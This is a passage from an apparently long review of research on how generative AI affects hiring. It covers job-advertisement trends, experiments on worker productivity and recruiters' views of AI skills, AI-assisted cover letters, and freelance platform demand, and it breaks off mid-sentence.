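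Both studies find that employers moved towards occupations less exposed to generative AI. The evidence that employers redesigned jobs is weaker, because the direction of the change depends on the country, the period or the scoring method, and no study has yet separated the effects of these factors.

In the Chinese data, an occupation whose exposure was 0.1 higher than another's lost about 12% more of its share of advertisements from late 2023 to early 2026. A broad category of tasks that was 0.1 more exposed lost only about 8% more. The same task appears in many occupations, some of which are growing. Care home managers write reports, for example, so report writing can remain common in advertisements while agencies hire fewer copywriters. These are average tendencies in widely scattered data, and Chen, Fang and colleagues say that a weak economy could produce the same pattern.

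### Fewer vacancies in exposed occupations

Dodini and Smith counted vacancies in Texas, comparing occupations more and less exposed to AI in the same industry. For every 10 percentage points of extra exposure, advertisements had fallen by 5% by the end of 2023 and by about 8% by early 2025. National results were similar. Firms that had existed throughout cut their advertisements by about as much, 8% to 9% by early 2026, so new firms that need fewer people were not the main cause. The existing firms also shifted their hiring towards less exposed occupations. These counts can't show whether employers also rewrote jobs.

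New York Fed economists, writing in Liberty Street Economics, used the same Lightcast data and Anthropic measure of exposure but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They also found that advertisements in exposed occupations had fallen relative to those in other occupations, but the gap began to open before 2022, did not widen faster after ChatGPT's release, and stabilised after 2023. If AI were gradually replacing people, the gap should have kept growing.

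Part of the disagreement is about the baseline. If advertisements for exposed occupations had already been falling by 4% a year relative to others, a further 8% fall over two years would continue the old trend, but it would look like an effect of AI if measured from the level just before ChatGPT's release. The designs also differ. Dodini and Smith compared occupations within industries, while the New York economists compared them across the economy and used an exposure of 0.2 as the cutoff. Even the within-industry comparison doesn't rule out an earlier decline in exposed jobs across all industries.

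Interest rates could explain such a decline. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*, Iscenko and Millet think the fall in advertisements, which began in 2022, fits the rise in interest rates better than it fits the arrival of language models.

Demand may also have fallen in some exposed occupations and risen in others. *Displacement or Complementarity?* (Zakerinia, Chen and Srinivasan, 2025) reports that demand and skill requirements fell in jobs that AI can largely do and rose in jobs in which people work with it. *Enhance or Eliminate?* (SUFE, 2026), a Harvard Business School article reprinted by Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, puts the fall in advertisements at 13% in occupations full of structured, repetitive tasks and the growth at 20% in those that AI could enhance. The data run from 2019 to March 2025.

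The researchers had ChatGPT rate more than 19,000 tasks in over 900 occupations. They based an occupation's potential for enhancement, or augmentation, on its mix of exposed and unexposed tasks, so jobs that combine the two score high. Their examples of such jobs are financial analysts, microbiologists and clinical neuropsychologists. Hiring of microbiologists and neuropsychologists also depends on factors other than AI, such as an ageing population, so the 20% may include growth that would have happened without AI.

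The distinction could still explain why studies with a single exposure scale find little change. If 60% of exposed advertisements were in the first group and 40% in the second, a 13% fall in the first and a 20% rise in the second would almost cancel out. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) compared more-exposed with less-exposed occupations and found no statistically significant response in either advertisements or layoffs. The Anthropic measure gives a higher score to tasks that people hand over to AI completely, so it identifies more of the jobs in the first group. That may be one reason why Dodini and Smith found a fall where others did not.

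Zakerinia, Chen and Srinivasan also found that employers listed 7% fewer skills for the occupations most open to automation. This would fit the way Autor and Thompson describe inventory clerks' work becoming simpler, but it is not reliable evidence of simpler jobs, because in Wiles and Horton's experiment a drafting tool alone removed 9% of the skills from administrative advertisements.

### Why total demand can hold up

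An 8% relative fall in advertisements for exposed occupations does not necessarily reduce the total number of advertisements. If a company advertising 100 exposed and 100 unexposed jobs replaces four of the exposed vacancies with unexposed ones, it has 96 and 104. Exposed advertisements are then about 8% lower relative to the others, but the company still advertises 200 jobs.

Dodini and Smith estimate that exposure to AI reduced total job advertisements in Texas by 1.8% in 2024 and 2.6% in 2025. They based this on each occupation's exposure and the state's mix of industries. The estimate depends on what happened to occupations with little exposure. The true loss is smaller if firms advertised more of those jobs because they needed fewer marketing assistants, and larger if companies that struggled to sell their products cut every kind of job.

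Liu and Webber (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, tested whether AI adoption changed the total number of job advertisements, using data from more than a million US firms between September 2023 and November 2025. Firms that had advertised for AI skills did not later advertise fewer jobs. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that AI adoption raised advertisements by between 0.04% and 0.13% in 2025, a negligible amount. Industries where more firms used AI did not advertise fewer jobs either. Liu and Webber conclude that if AI has badly hurt some occupations, firms have made up for it by hiring for others.

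This result and the one from Texas conflict more than that explanation suggests, because Dodini and Smith found that whole firms with exposed jobs had cut their advertising. But the two studies classify firms differently. Dodini and Smith count a firm as exposed if language models can do much of the work it used to advertise. Liu and Webber looked at whether a firm had asked for AI or machine-learning skills, and companies that recruit machine-learning engineers are often growing. An agency that bought a chatbot subscription and stopped replacing copywriters who left would count as exposed in the first study and as a non-adopter in the second. Liu and Webber's data also begin ten months after ChatGPT's release, so they would miss any lasting cuts that firms made before then.

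The University of Maryland's *New Data Challenges AI Job Loss Narrative* (2026) gives the most optimistic account. It summarises a study of 155 million US job advertisements since 2018, taken from employers' own career pages. This avoids many of the repeats and staffing agencies on job boards but leaves out small firms without a career page. The researchers found no link between AI adoption and falling advertisements, and sectors where AI hiring grew fastest often had stronger demand overall. As in Liu and Webber's study, that pattern may only mean that growing sectors hire more of everyone, including AI specialists.

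Whether demand has fallen also depends on the starting date. The Maryland researchers report that total advertisements remain above their pre-pandemic level. But LinkUp's *AI Jobs* (2026), a summary by the company that supplied the data, shows that advertisements peaked at 6,988,023 in the first quarter of 2022 and have declined since. It counts 532,475 entry-level advertisements in the last quarter of 2025. If those were 12.6% of the total, the share Maryland reports for the whole year, there were about 4.2 million advertisements, 40% fewer than at the peak. LinkUp attributes the decline to earlier over-hiring and worries about tariffs. That is plausible, since the decline began before ChatGPT, but we can't tell from the total how much of it AI caused.

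The Maryland researchers see the entry-level share as good news for new graduates, because it was higher than in any of the previous eight years except during the hiring boom after the pandemic. The New York economists similarly found that junior and senior vacancies in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel. Dodini and Smith still expect newcomers to suffer most. Fewer than half of the jobs firms typically advertise online ask for more than two years' experience, so any cut in advertising falls heavily on people with little experience.

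The entry-level share of job advertisements across the whole economy includes jobs in shops and care homes, so it can rise while a graduate who wants to write marketing copy finds fewer openings. It can also rise while young people's employment lags in occupations exposed to AI. Using payroll data, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) estimates that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less-exposed peers.

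## Experiments with workers and recruiters

Job advertisements and payroll records make it hard to isolate the effect of AI, because interest rates and hiring also changed within the same few years. In experiments, researchers randomly choose who may use an AI tool, or which CVs mention AI skills, so the groups are otherwise the same on average. Most of these experiments are short, and hardly any lead to an actual hire. But they can test whether AI narrows the gap between strong and weak workers, whether recruiters prefer applicants with AI skills, and whether recruiters can still learn anything about applicants from letters written with AI's help.

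### How much weaker workers gain

In the best-known early experiment, run in 2023, Noy and Zhang gave writing tasks to 444 college-educated professionals and let some of them use ChatGPT. ChatGPT raised the quality of their work by about 0.45 standard deviations and cut the time they took by about 0.83, according to *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026). The standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.45 moves an average writer ahead of about two-thirds of the people working without AI. The weaker writers gained more.

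Studies inside companies similarly found that AI helped less skilled workers most. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave an AI tool to consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks suited to the tool, the weaker half improved by about 43% and the stronger half by 17%. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents. With an AI assistant, novices and less skilled agents resolved 30% to 34% more problems per hour, while the most experienced agents hardly improved.

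These studies compare people whom an employer had already selected, or who all had a college education. Even the weakest consultant at a leading firm is a strong office worker by most standards, so the results can't show whether AI narrows the gap between people whom employers would normally hire for different jobs.

Cruces and colleagues therefore recruited 1,174 Argentinians aged 25 to 45 between September and November 2025. The less educated group had finished secondary school and at most a small part of a degree or technical course, while the others had completed more than half of one. Everyone received an email from a fictional boss about a business problem, consulted several sources, and wrote a reply explaining the cause and proposing a solution. Some, chosen at random, could use an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The top third of each group earned about $18 in supermarket vouchers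 and the bottom third earned nothing. The table shows average scores in standard deviations, relative to the average for less educated people without AI.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Less educated | 0 | 1.24 |
| More educated | 0.55 | 1.38 |
| Gap | 0.55 | 0.14 |

AI greatly improved the scores of both the more and the less educated group and closed three-quarters of the gap between them. If scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, a randomly chosen person from the more educated group would outscore one from the less educated group about 65% of the time without AI and about 54% of the time with it. Education would then be only slightly better than chance as a hiring criterion for this task when people use AI.

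A test that is too easy would also narrow the gap, because strong participants would reach the maximum score. Cruces and colleagues report that scores with AI still varied widely, so the test's difficulty is unlikely to be the main explanation.

Right after the task, all participants answered questions about the problem without AI. Less educated people who had used the assistant scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than those who had not, so relying on it had not stopped them from understanding the problem. But they still scored 0.20 standard deviations lower than their more educated counterparts. An employer who expects staff to handle such tasks with AI has less reason to insist on a degree than one who needs them to defend their reasoning in a meeting.

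It is uncertain how far this applies to real jobs. The session took 21 minutes on average and needed no knowledge of a particular firm, whereas an employee has to know which customers matter and whom to ask. The result also depends on the task. Cruces and colleagues cite an experiment by Haslberger and colleagues with a representative British sample, in which more educated people did no better than others even without AI, so there was no education gap for AI to close.

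In some settings AI helped stronger performers more than weaker ones. Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business adviser. On average it changed neither revenue nor profit, but businesses that had been doing well gained and those that had been doing badly lost. Among more than 160,000 software developers, Daniotti and colleagues found that the productivity gains went mostly to experienced ones. But in three experiments with 4,867 developers, Cui and colleagues had found that less experienced people gained more from a coding assistant.

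One possible explanation is that AI narrows gaps when a task includes the information needed to do it and everyone can recognise a good answer. But an entrepreneur who asks AI for advice has to decide which suggestion suits the business, and someone with poor judgement may pick a harmful one. This would also fit the shift towards experienced developers that Westby and colleagues found in job advertisements, since much of a developer's work is now deciding whether to accept AI-written code.

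### Skill at using AI as a new difference

The gap that remained in Argentina may partly reflect skill at using the assistant, because more educated participants gave it structured instructions more often. Anand and Idan (2026) study this skill directly in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*. They call it AI interaction competence and define it as the ability to give a model clear instructions, check its output and improve the result step by step. Employers who ask for AI literacy want something close to this.

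One experiment involved 179 students at Texas A&M University, most of them engineering undergraduates. They spent at least three hours a day for three days learning how language models work. Some were randomly assigned to use only the free version of ChatGPT, while the rest could use anything except a language model. Those with ChatGPT did better on average in the exam that followed. Neither students' grades nor their prior knowledge predicted who gained. The gains were large for students with high AI competence, but small or even negative for those with low competence.

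The lottery randomly assigned who used ChatGPT, but not how competent students were with AI. Students rated their own competence in a survey beforehand, and Anand and Idan treat it as an open question whether people judge their own knowledge accurately. Students who say they are good with AI may also be more confident or more interested in the exam's subject, language models. The exam also tested what students had learned, so it is only indirect evidence of how well they would do a job using AI.

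Anand and Idan also tried to help beginners by giving some of those using ChatGPT a map of the topics to study and a suggested order. These beginners' results varied less. That would interest employers, because giving workers a checklist is cheaper than hiring more selectively. But beginners with ChatGPT were divided among four versions of the experiment. If half the students had ChatGPT and half of those were beginners, each version had about 11 of them, too few to measure a change in variation reliably.

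The finding that grades didn't matter need not contradict the Argentine result. Engineering students at one university differ much less from each other in education than adults who left school at 18 differ from those who nearly finished a degree. Among similar graduates, AI literacy could well be the larger difference, which would give employers a reason to look for it.

### Recruiters choosing between two CVs

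Stephany, Teutloff and Leone tested whether people who hire look for AI skills. In August and September 2025 they recruited 1,725 people with hiring experience, nearly all from the United Kingdom and the United States, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each saw 10 to 15 pairs of invented CVs for an office assistant, a graphic designer or a software engineer, and chose whom to invite to an interview, for a total of 22,195 choices. Some CVs listed no AI skills, some listed them without proof, and some backed them with a short-course certificate from LinkedIn, a university or a technology company.

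If recruiters ignored AI skills, each of two otherwise equally qualified candidates would win half the time. Candidates with AI skills won more often, by about 8 to 15 percentage points. The table shows the range across the four ways of presenting the skills, along with what recruiters thought of AI skills, judging by their comments.

| Job | Candidate with AI skills chosen | Positive comments | Negative comments |
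|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | 60–71% | 73% | 22% |
| Office assistant | 55–60% | 70% | 25% |
| Graphic designer | about 50–62% | 49% | 44% |

Graphic designers who only claimed AI skills did little better than designers without them. Stephany and colleagues suggest that recruiters doubt whether a candidate who relies on image generators has creative ability of their own. Recruiters may have the same doubt about writers, but the experiment did not include a writing job.

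The effect was larger for software engineers partly because of the AI skills their CVs listed. These included AI development skills, such as machine learning with PyTorch and building applications on language models. The office assistants' CVs listed AI literacy skills, such as automated reports and AI-powered scheduling, so the office assistant result of 55% to 60% is the better guide to the value of AI literacy.

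Certificates added little to an unproven claim of AI skills. Among equally matched candidates, those with a company certificate were invited 62% of the time and those with a university certificate 61%, and neither result differed from that for an unproven claim by more than the margin of error. When the candidate was older or less educated than the rival, a LinkedIn certificate helped less than an unproven claim in all three jobs. Spence's theory predicts the opposite, since anyone can type "prompt engineering" into a CV without any effort. Perhaps recruiters planned to check the claim at the interview, or thought a short online course was no better evidence than the claim.

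Stephany and colleagues single out office assistants without a degree as an exception. A university certificate raised these candidates' chance of an invitation by up to 25 percentage points, and the researchers conclude that it clearly outperformed a bare claim of AI skills. But on the scale their statistical model uses, the certificate's effect was 1.02 and the claim's was 0.93, each with a margin of error of about ±0.27, so the difference is too small to support that conclusion. The estimates do support the broader point that mentioning AI skills in any form helped these candidates a lot.

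AI skills also offset the disadvantage of being older. When neither candidate mentioned AI, recruiters chose a candidate of about 60 over one of about 32 only 30% to 38% of the time. Adding AI certificates raised that share to roughly half for older software engineers. Recruiters may take AI skills as a sign that an older applicant keeps up with new tools, and that impression would then help the applicant more than the skills themselves.

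Recruiters who used AI every day or week picked software engineers with AI skills nearly 75% of the time. Those who used it once a month or less picked candidates with AI skills only about 50% to 55% of the time, whatever the job. Since more people use AI every year, this preference might spread. Frequent users might also overvalue the skill.

A forced choice between two similar CVs can make a weak preference look strong. If 76 out of 100 recruiters didn't care about AI skills and chose at random, while the other 24 always chose the candidate who had them, that candidate would win 62 times on average (38 + 24), which is the result for company certificates. Among 80 real applications, candidates differ in experience, salary expectations and spelling, so a preference that only breaks ties would seldom decide who is chosen.

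In the pairs of equally matched candidates, the rival had no other skill in place of the AI skills, so a recruiter who likes any extra qualification would also have picked the candidate with AI skills. Koll and colleagues similarly found that, under their strictest controls, job adverts offered no more pay for skills in using AI than for other new skills. But in some pairs with an older or less educated candidate, Stephany and colleagues gave the rival a certificate unrelated to AI, such as one in project management, and AI skills still helped.

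Microsoft, which sells AI tools to employers, funded the study through its AI Economy Institute. That is a reason to want confirmation from researchers with other funding, and above all from studies of employers who don't know they are being observed, though it doesn't make the result wrong.

### Real applications to real employers

In a correspondence experiment, researchers send applications to real vacancies and count the replies. Firpo, Niemann and Danilov (2025), in *The Elusive Returns to AI Skills*, sent 1,185 applications to British employers and randomly added advanced AI qualifications, which the employers had not asked for, to some of the CVs. Overall, the qualifications made no statistically significant difference to the number of callbacks.

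The applications went out in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, as *Did employers value an AI-related qualification in 2021?* (2026), an economics blog's discussion of the paper, points out. They were for entry-level jobs asking for at most one year's experience, in finance, human resources, IT, logistics, marketing and engineering. Callbacks did rise in two of these fields:

| | With AI qualification | Without | Probability of a gap this large by chance |
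|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing, interview invitations | 16% | 7% | 7.5% |
| Marketing, any positive reply | 24% | 12% | 4.3% |
| Engineering, interview invitations | 10% | 4% | 16.3% |
| Engineering, any positive reply | 20% | 8% | 2.4% |

The doubling in positive replies is based on small groups. The 1,185 applications were spread over six fields and two kinds of CV, which leaves about 100 in each group, so the gap in marketing interviews is about nine invitations. The blog warns that some results will look significant by chance if researchers run enough tests. With six independent fields and the usual 5% threshold, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. The standard correction for testing six fields lowers the threshold to about 0.8%, and none of the four results in the table meets it.

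Firpo and colleagues also surveyed more than 700 people with hiring experience to check whether employers had overlooked the qualifications. The respondents noticed them and took them as a sign of stronger technical skills but weaker social skills, which could cancel out for an entry-level job in human resources. However, busy recruiters may miss qualifications that survey respondents notice when reading a single CV carefully.

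The results of the experiments with invented CVs and with real vacancies seem to differ by more than chance would explain. In the first, recruiters chose candidates with a company certificate 62% of the time and their rivals 38%, so they were 1.6 times as likely to pick the candidate with AI skills. If real employers had the same preference and called back 10% of ordinary applicants, they would call back about 16% of those with AI skills. An experiment with 1,185 applications would probably have detected that six-point gap. This conversion is crude, but it suggests that either the preference hardly existed in 2021 or people express it more readily in a survey than they act on it.

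The qualifications may also have been wrong for the jobs. An advanced AI qualification in 2021 had nothing to do with chatbots, and a logistics firm hiring a junior clerk had little use for it. Firpo and colleagues found stronger responses in industries less exposed to AI, the opposite of what we would expect if employers wanted people to work with AI they already had. They call that analysis exploratory, and the pattern may be another chance result from a small sample.

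*Artificial Intelligence Capital and Employment Prospects* (Drydakis, 2024) found that graduates who had taken a university module on AI in business received more interview invitations, and for jobs with higher hourly wages. Economics students at an English university took the module in 2022. Drydakis then sent matched applications from graduates with and without it to the same firms, in ten occupations. The preference for graduates with the module was strongest among firms with more than 250 employees, and the results held for both men and women.

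The applications must have gone out between the module in 2022 and the paper's publication in March 2024, a period that includes ChatGPT's release. Some employers may therefore have read "AI" on a CV when AI was being widely discussed. The higher wages show that better-paying firms were keener on these applicants, but not that a firm would pay them more for the same job. A taught module about using AI in business is closer than an advanced qualification to what most employers now mean by AI skills.

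Both British experiments took place too early to show how employers behave now. In January 2026, researchers at the University of Hong Kong and other universities registered a large correspondence experiment with current employers, *The Demand for Artificial Intelligence Ability* (Cao and colleagues, 2026). They planned to send 50,000 invented applications between February and August 2026 and track the callbacks. The registration contains no results. If half of the applications mention AI ability and about 10% of all applications get a callback, a difference of about half a percentage point between the two groups' callback rates would be statistically significant.

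Many recruiters now probably have a mild preference for AI skills, especially for technical jobs and when they use AI themselves. Nobody has measured how many more interviews this preference brings an applicant today.

### Telling experts from non-experts

A tool that makes people's work more alike also makes their applications more alike. Whether that prevents an employer from finding good applicants depends on who gains most from the tool. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright) models this with a formula much like Frankel and Kartik's, in which the quality of a letter is the sum of effort, expertise, the boost from AI and luck.

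Suppose an expert's letter scores 6 without AI and a non-expert's scores 4. The result depends on how the boost is divided:

| Boost for the expert | Boost for the non-expert | Scores with AI | What the recruiter learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 7 and 7 | Nothing |
| 3 | 1 | 9 and 5 | More than before |
| 0 | 6 | 6 and 10 | More than before, if the recruiter knows that the duller letter comes from the expert |

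Cover letters become less informative when AI raises weaker applicants' writing to about the level of stronger applicants' writing. They become more informative when AI widens the gap, or reverses it so completely that recruiters learn to treat a better letter as a sign of a weaker applicant. Such a reversal is mostly of theoretical interest, but AI could plausibly help experts more, and so widen the gap, when using it well takes knowledge of the field.

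To find out which case is realistic, Cowgill and colleagues ran an experiment with 343 writers and 801 evaluators in spring and summer 2023. Some writers applied for jobs in data science or management consulting, and others pitched investors a business idea in retail or education. All the writers worked in one field where they had experience and one where they had none, and tried to sound like an expert in both. They wrote each text without ChatGPT, then had the chance to rewrite it with ChatGPT. The evaluators, who had experience in the same fields, each read eight texts. They knew which writers could use ChatGPT, and estimated the probability that each writer had real experience.

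ChatGPT raised the texts' average rating from 2.83 to 2.91 out of 5 and their reading level from the last year of high school to the last year of college. Ratings also became less spread out. Evaluators still estimated, on average, that 45% of the writers were experts, but Cowgill and colleagues report that screening errors rose by 4% to 9%.

That range needs some unpacking. The 4% measures how unsure evaluators were, and the 9% is an increase in the average logarithm of their errors. The plain average of the squared errors rose by only 0.003, from about 0.30, a change of 1% that could easily be chance. The distribution of the guesses explains how all of these can be true:

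| Evaluators' guesses | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 22% | 19% |
| Confident and wrong | 17% | 16% |
| Less certain | 61% | 65% |

Evaluators made fewer excellent guesses when writers had ChatGPT, but also fewer terrible ones. On a logarithmic scale, losing an excellent guess counts for much more than avoiding a terrible one, so the measured error rises. An employer who mainly wants to avoid hiring an impostor might not see this change as a loss. The safest conclusion is that ChatGPT made evaluators less sure of themselves.

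The evaluators also had little accuracy to lose. Over the whole experiment, they gave real experts an average 47% chance of being experts, and the others 43%. Answering "about 50%" every time would have given an average squared error of 0.25, lower than the evaluators' 0.30 when nobody used ChatGPT. Cowgill and colleagues note that decades of research have found employers and investors to be poor judges of talent. Before 2022, cover letters were less useful to recruiters than complaints about AI might suggest, at least when recruiters had nothing else to read.

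A weakness of the design is that the version with ChatGPT always came second, so part of the improvement may come from having a second try. Writers may also have secretly used ChatGPT for the first version. Cowgill and colleagues excluded those who admitted it, but any who hid it would make the measured effect too small.

The effect also differed by the writers' country. Among writers from English-speaking countries, ChatGPT helped non-experts more than experts, which made their texts harder to tell apart. Among those from other countries, it helped experts more, and evaluators became better at judging them on one of the two main measures of error. Cowgill and colleagues think that an expert with weak English still knows the English terms of the trade and can use them to direct ChatGPT and correct its drafts. Someone with neither the language nor the expertise can't tell whether a draft is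 good. A firm that recruits internationally might therefore learn more from AI-assisted letters than from letters that mostly reveal who grew up speaking English.

Evaluators were also willing to pay slightly more for independent evidence, such as a background check on a job applicant, when the writer could use ChatGPT. They offered $39.37 on average, compared with $37.27 when the writer could not. In a follow-up survey about hiring, the alternative they named most often was an interview. The $2 difference is small, but it is consistent with Spence's theory, which predicts that recruiters will look for other evidence when a signal becomes easier to produce.

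### Better letters and no more interviews

In a Dutch experiment from spring 2024, recruiters at real companies reacted to AI-assisted application letters. *AI maakt solliciteren makkelijker, maar matching moeilijker* (Wicker, Zaccaria and colleagues, 2026) reports that 80% of Dutch firms use letters to screen applicants and 94% use CVs. The same four economists give the full results in *Labor Market Signals* (Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues).

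The economists invited 137 students at two Dutch universities, all close to graduating and looking for work, to write a cover letter for an entry-level job at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. Part of the experiment was a lottery that gave some students access to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, and a ten-minute lesson in using it. The others had a lesson on LinkedIn, and ChatGPT was blocked on their computers. Two recruiters from the chosen firm read each letter and CV without knowing about the lottery. The writers of the three best letters won up to €500, and recruiters could ask to meet promising candidates.

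Letters from the ChatGPT group scored 0.22 standard deviations higher, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. As in Noy and Zhang's experiment, the weakest letters gained most, about 0.32 standard deviations. But recruiters did not report being significantly more likely to invite the writers to an interview.

Abbas Nejad and colleagues explain this by looking at the parts of the letter. ChatGPT significantly improved the introduction and the closing, but recruiters' interest in meeting a candidate depended mostly on the letter's clarity and its motivation section, neither of which improved significantly. Students asked for help with the content of the motivation section in 73% of the conversations with ChatGPT, but a model without information about an applicant can only produce general reasons for wanting to work at a bank. As for clarity, the letters contained over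 a third fewer language mistakes, but they used longer words and were harder to read.

The explanation is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak. ChatGPT improved the closing by 0.28 standard deviations and the motivation section by 0.15, but with 137 students the margin of error on each is about 0.22, so the two effects could be equal. The interview result is similarly imprecise. ChatGPT could have lowered the odds of a higher interview rating by a quarter or more than doubled them. Abbas Nejad and colleagues call this effect negligible, but the experiment was too small to establish that.

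The recruiters also had the students' CVs, which ChatGPT could not change. This makes the experiment more realistic than one that uses letters alone, and may be the simplest reason why better letters made so little difference. If the letter is only a small part of the decision, improving it by 0.22 standard deviations will hardly affect the recruiter's overall assessment.

GPT-3.5 is also very old by 2026 standards. A current model can write the letter using the applicant's CV, the firm's website and the applicant's answers to questions about why they want the job. That might improve the motivation section, which recruiters cared about most. If it did, the applicant would get more interviews at first, but recruiters would lose the part of the letter that was still informative.

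In a second experiment, Abbas Nejad and colleagues gave some of the letters to 401 other recruiters. Some knew exactly which letters ChatGPT had helped with, while the rest knew only that it had helped with some of them. Recruiters who had to guess which ones did no better than chance. Knowing made no difference to the average score, but recruiters who knew gave higher marks to the best letters written without AI and were more likely to invite those applicants to the next stage. Strong writers who don't use AI therefore benefit if the recruiter knows this, but they have no easy way to prove it.

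Applicants who gain most from ChatGPT have the most reason not to disclose that they used it. Wicker does not consider compulsory disclosure an effective solution for now and expects employers to replace cover letters with short introductory interviews, according to IO+'s *AI improves cover letters, not hiring chances* (2026).

Abbas Nejad and colleagues also used the experiments to set the parameters of a labour market model in which firms match applicants to jobs on the basis of letters. In the model, firms know that AI inflates weak applicants' letters, so they trust all letters less and match people to jobs less well. They estimate that this reduces the market's output by up to 0.8%, compared with a market in which no applicants use language models. The estimate depends on how much firms rely on letters, and would be smaller if they switched to interviews.

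How much an employer loses also depends on how people will work once hired. In Argentina, only a small gap remained between more and less educated people when both used AI for a task. An employer who can't distinguish two such people by their AI-assisted letters loses little if both will use the same tools on the job. But Cowgill and colleagues' evaluators were trying to identify people who had worked as data scientists or consultants, and a polished letter doesn't give an applicant that experience.

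Abbas Nejad and colleagues also had ChatGPT grade the letters by the recruiters' criteria. It consistently gave higher scores to the letters it had helped to write, although it wasn't told which ones they were. Employers who screen applications with a language model could therefore favour applicants who used one to write them, even when a human reader would see no reason to invite them to an interview.

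## Freelance platforms: demand for writing and the value of a well-written application

The experiments with cover letters involved a few hundred writers, and almost none of them got a job at the end. Freelance platforms such as Upwork and Freelancer.com hold records of millions of real hires. A client advertises a task, freelancers from many countries apply with a price and a short letter, and the client picks one and later rates the work. The platform stores every step, including failed applications. These records cover both the demand for writing and the value of a well-written application, because clients buy articles and translations on the platforms, and freelancers usually have to write a letter to apply for any task, even programming.

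### Fewer short writing jobs

A freelance contract often covers a single task, so a language model that can do the task can replace the whole contract. A shop owner who would have paid a freelancer for one "About us" page can write it with ChatGPT instead, whereas an agency that uses a language model to draft copy may keep its marketing assistant and change what the assistant does. Language models should therefore affect freelance advertisements faster and more strongly than ordinary employment.

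Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, followed more than 3 million advertisements on a large platform from January 2021 to September 2023. Using the skill tags that clients attach to their advertisements, they grouped the jobs into 116 clusters, such as blog writing or Japanese translation. Then they had GPT-4o sort the clusters by what the first version of ChatGPT could do, and corrected its answers by hand:

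- In 12 substitutable clusters, mostly writing and translation, somebody without expertise could use a language model to do the work about as well as an expert.
- In 59 complementary clusters, such as web development, the work still needed an expert, but the expert could finish in half the time.
- In 45 unaffected clusters, including graphic design, a language model saved an expert less time than that.

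Advertisements for substitutable work fell by 7% after ChatGPT's release, while those for complementary and unaffected work grew. Relative to unaffected work, the fall was about 25% in a difference-in-differences estimate. More than half of that gap is growth that writers and translators missed. The effect varied a lot by type of work: −59% for "About us" pages, −52% for property descriptions and −23% for translation between Western European languages. Among jobs that need AI development skills, advertisements rose by 24% for machine-learning programming and by 179% for AI-powered chatbots. The effect on complementary work as a whole was not significant, so AI making freelancers faster did not by itself bring them more work.

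Short jobs account for most of the fall. The percentages below come from the published estimates, and only the first is statistically significant.

| Expected length of the job | Advertisements for substitutable work, relative to unaffected work |
|---|---|
| Up to 3 weeks | −25% |
| 3 to 9 weeks | −13% |
| 9 to 18 weeks | −11% |
| 18 to 52 weeks | −6% |

The remaining writing jobs were therefore longer on average. A client who needs a writer for six months probably wants them to do more than produce text, such as learn the product and talk to the sales team.

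Demand for beginners also fell in the complementary clusters. Clients can say in an advertisement whether they are willing to hire an inexperienced freelancer cheaply. Advertisements open to beginners fell by about 15%, while those for experienced freelancers hardly changed. Teutloff and colleagues suggest that AI made firms' own junior staff more productive, so firms needed fewer junior freelancers. That would move work from the platform into firms without reducing the total.

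AI may also have reduced demand in the comparison group. Graphic design and illustration count as unaffected because the first ChatGPT could not produce pictures, but image generators were spreading in the same months, and Demirci, Hannane and Zhu found that advertisements for image work fell too. If AI was already shrinking part of the comparison group, the true fall in writing is larger than 25%. Using 1.4 million advertisements from July 2021 to July 2023, they estimated a 21% fall for jobs that AI can easily automate, measured against manual work, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*. The two estimates are similar even though they use different comparison groups.

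Freelancers' losses look smaller than the fall in advertisements. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* summarises a study by Hui and colleagues, who found that freelancers in exposed occupations won 2% fewer contracts and earned 5% less after the new tools arrived. One reason may be that writers can take on other kinds of work. Another may be that many advertisements never lead to a hire, and the clients least committed to hiring were perhaps the first to turn to ChatGPT.

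Top-performing freelancers lost more contracts and more income than weaker ones, according to INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work*, a press release from the publisher of the same study. Many newcomers joined at the same time, according to Knowledge at Wharton, which describes research by Yiu, Seamans and Raj on 6.6 million records of 312,143 freelancers. This resembles what happened to inventory clerks in Autor and Thompson's account, except that the number of clerks grew while the number of freelance contracts fell, presumably because many clients no longer needed to hire anyone.

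Upwork is more optimistic. It told Axios that generative AI was replacing simple, repetitive work and creating demand for AI-related jobs (*AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study*, 2025). In Upwork's *In-Demand Skills 2026*, demand for skills with AI in the name grew by 109% in a year, compared with 23% for the other skills in the report. Demand for AI video generation and editing grew by 329%. Upwork earns its money from freelance contracts, so it has a reason to emphasize growth. Growth rates without the starting numbers also do not show whether the new jobs replaced the lost ones.

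### Whether clients still pay for skill and reputation

Clients who still hire a person may care less about whom they hire. In the experiments, ChatGPT brought weak writers' work closer to that of strong writers. If clients expect this, they have more reason to choose a writer on price rather than skill. Economists call this the commoditisation of labour.

Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, tested the idea on 49,610 Upwork freelancers who won 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. For each quarter, they built a statistical model that predicts how many contracts a freelancer wins, based on the freelancer's self-description, credentials, reputation on the platform, and hourly rate. They then divided each prediction among these four groups of information with Shapley values, a method from game theory. The method adds the groups to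 the model in every possible order and averages how much the prediction changes when each one is added. If the model predicts more contracts than average for a translator, the Shapley values show how much of the difference comes from her reviews and how much from her price.

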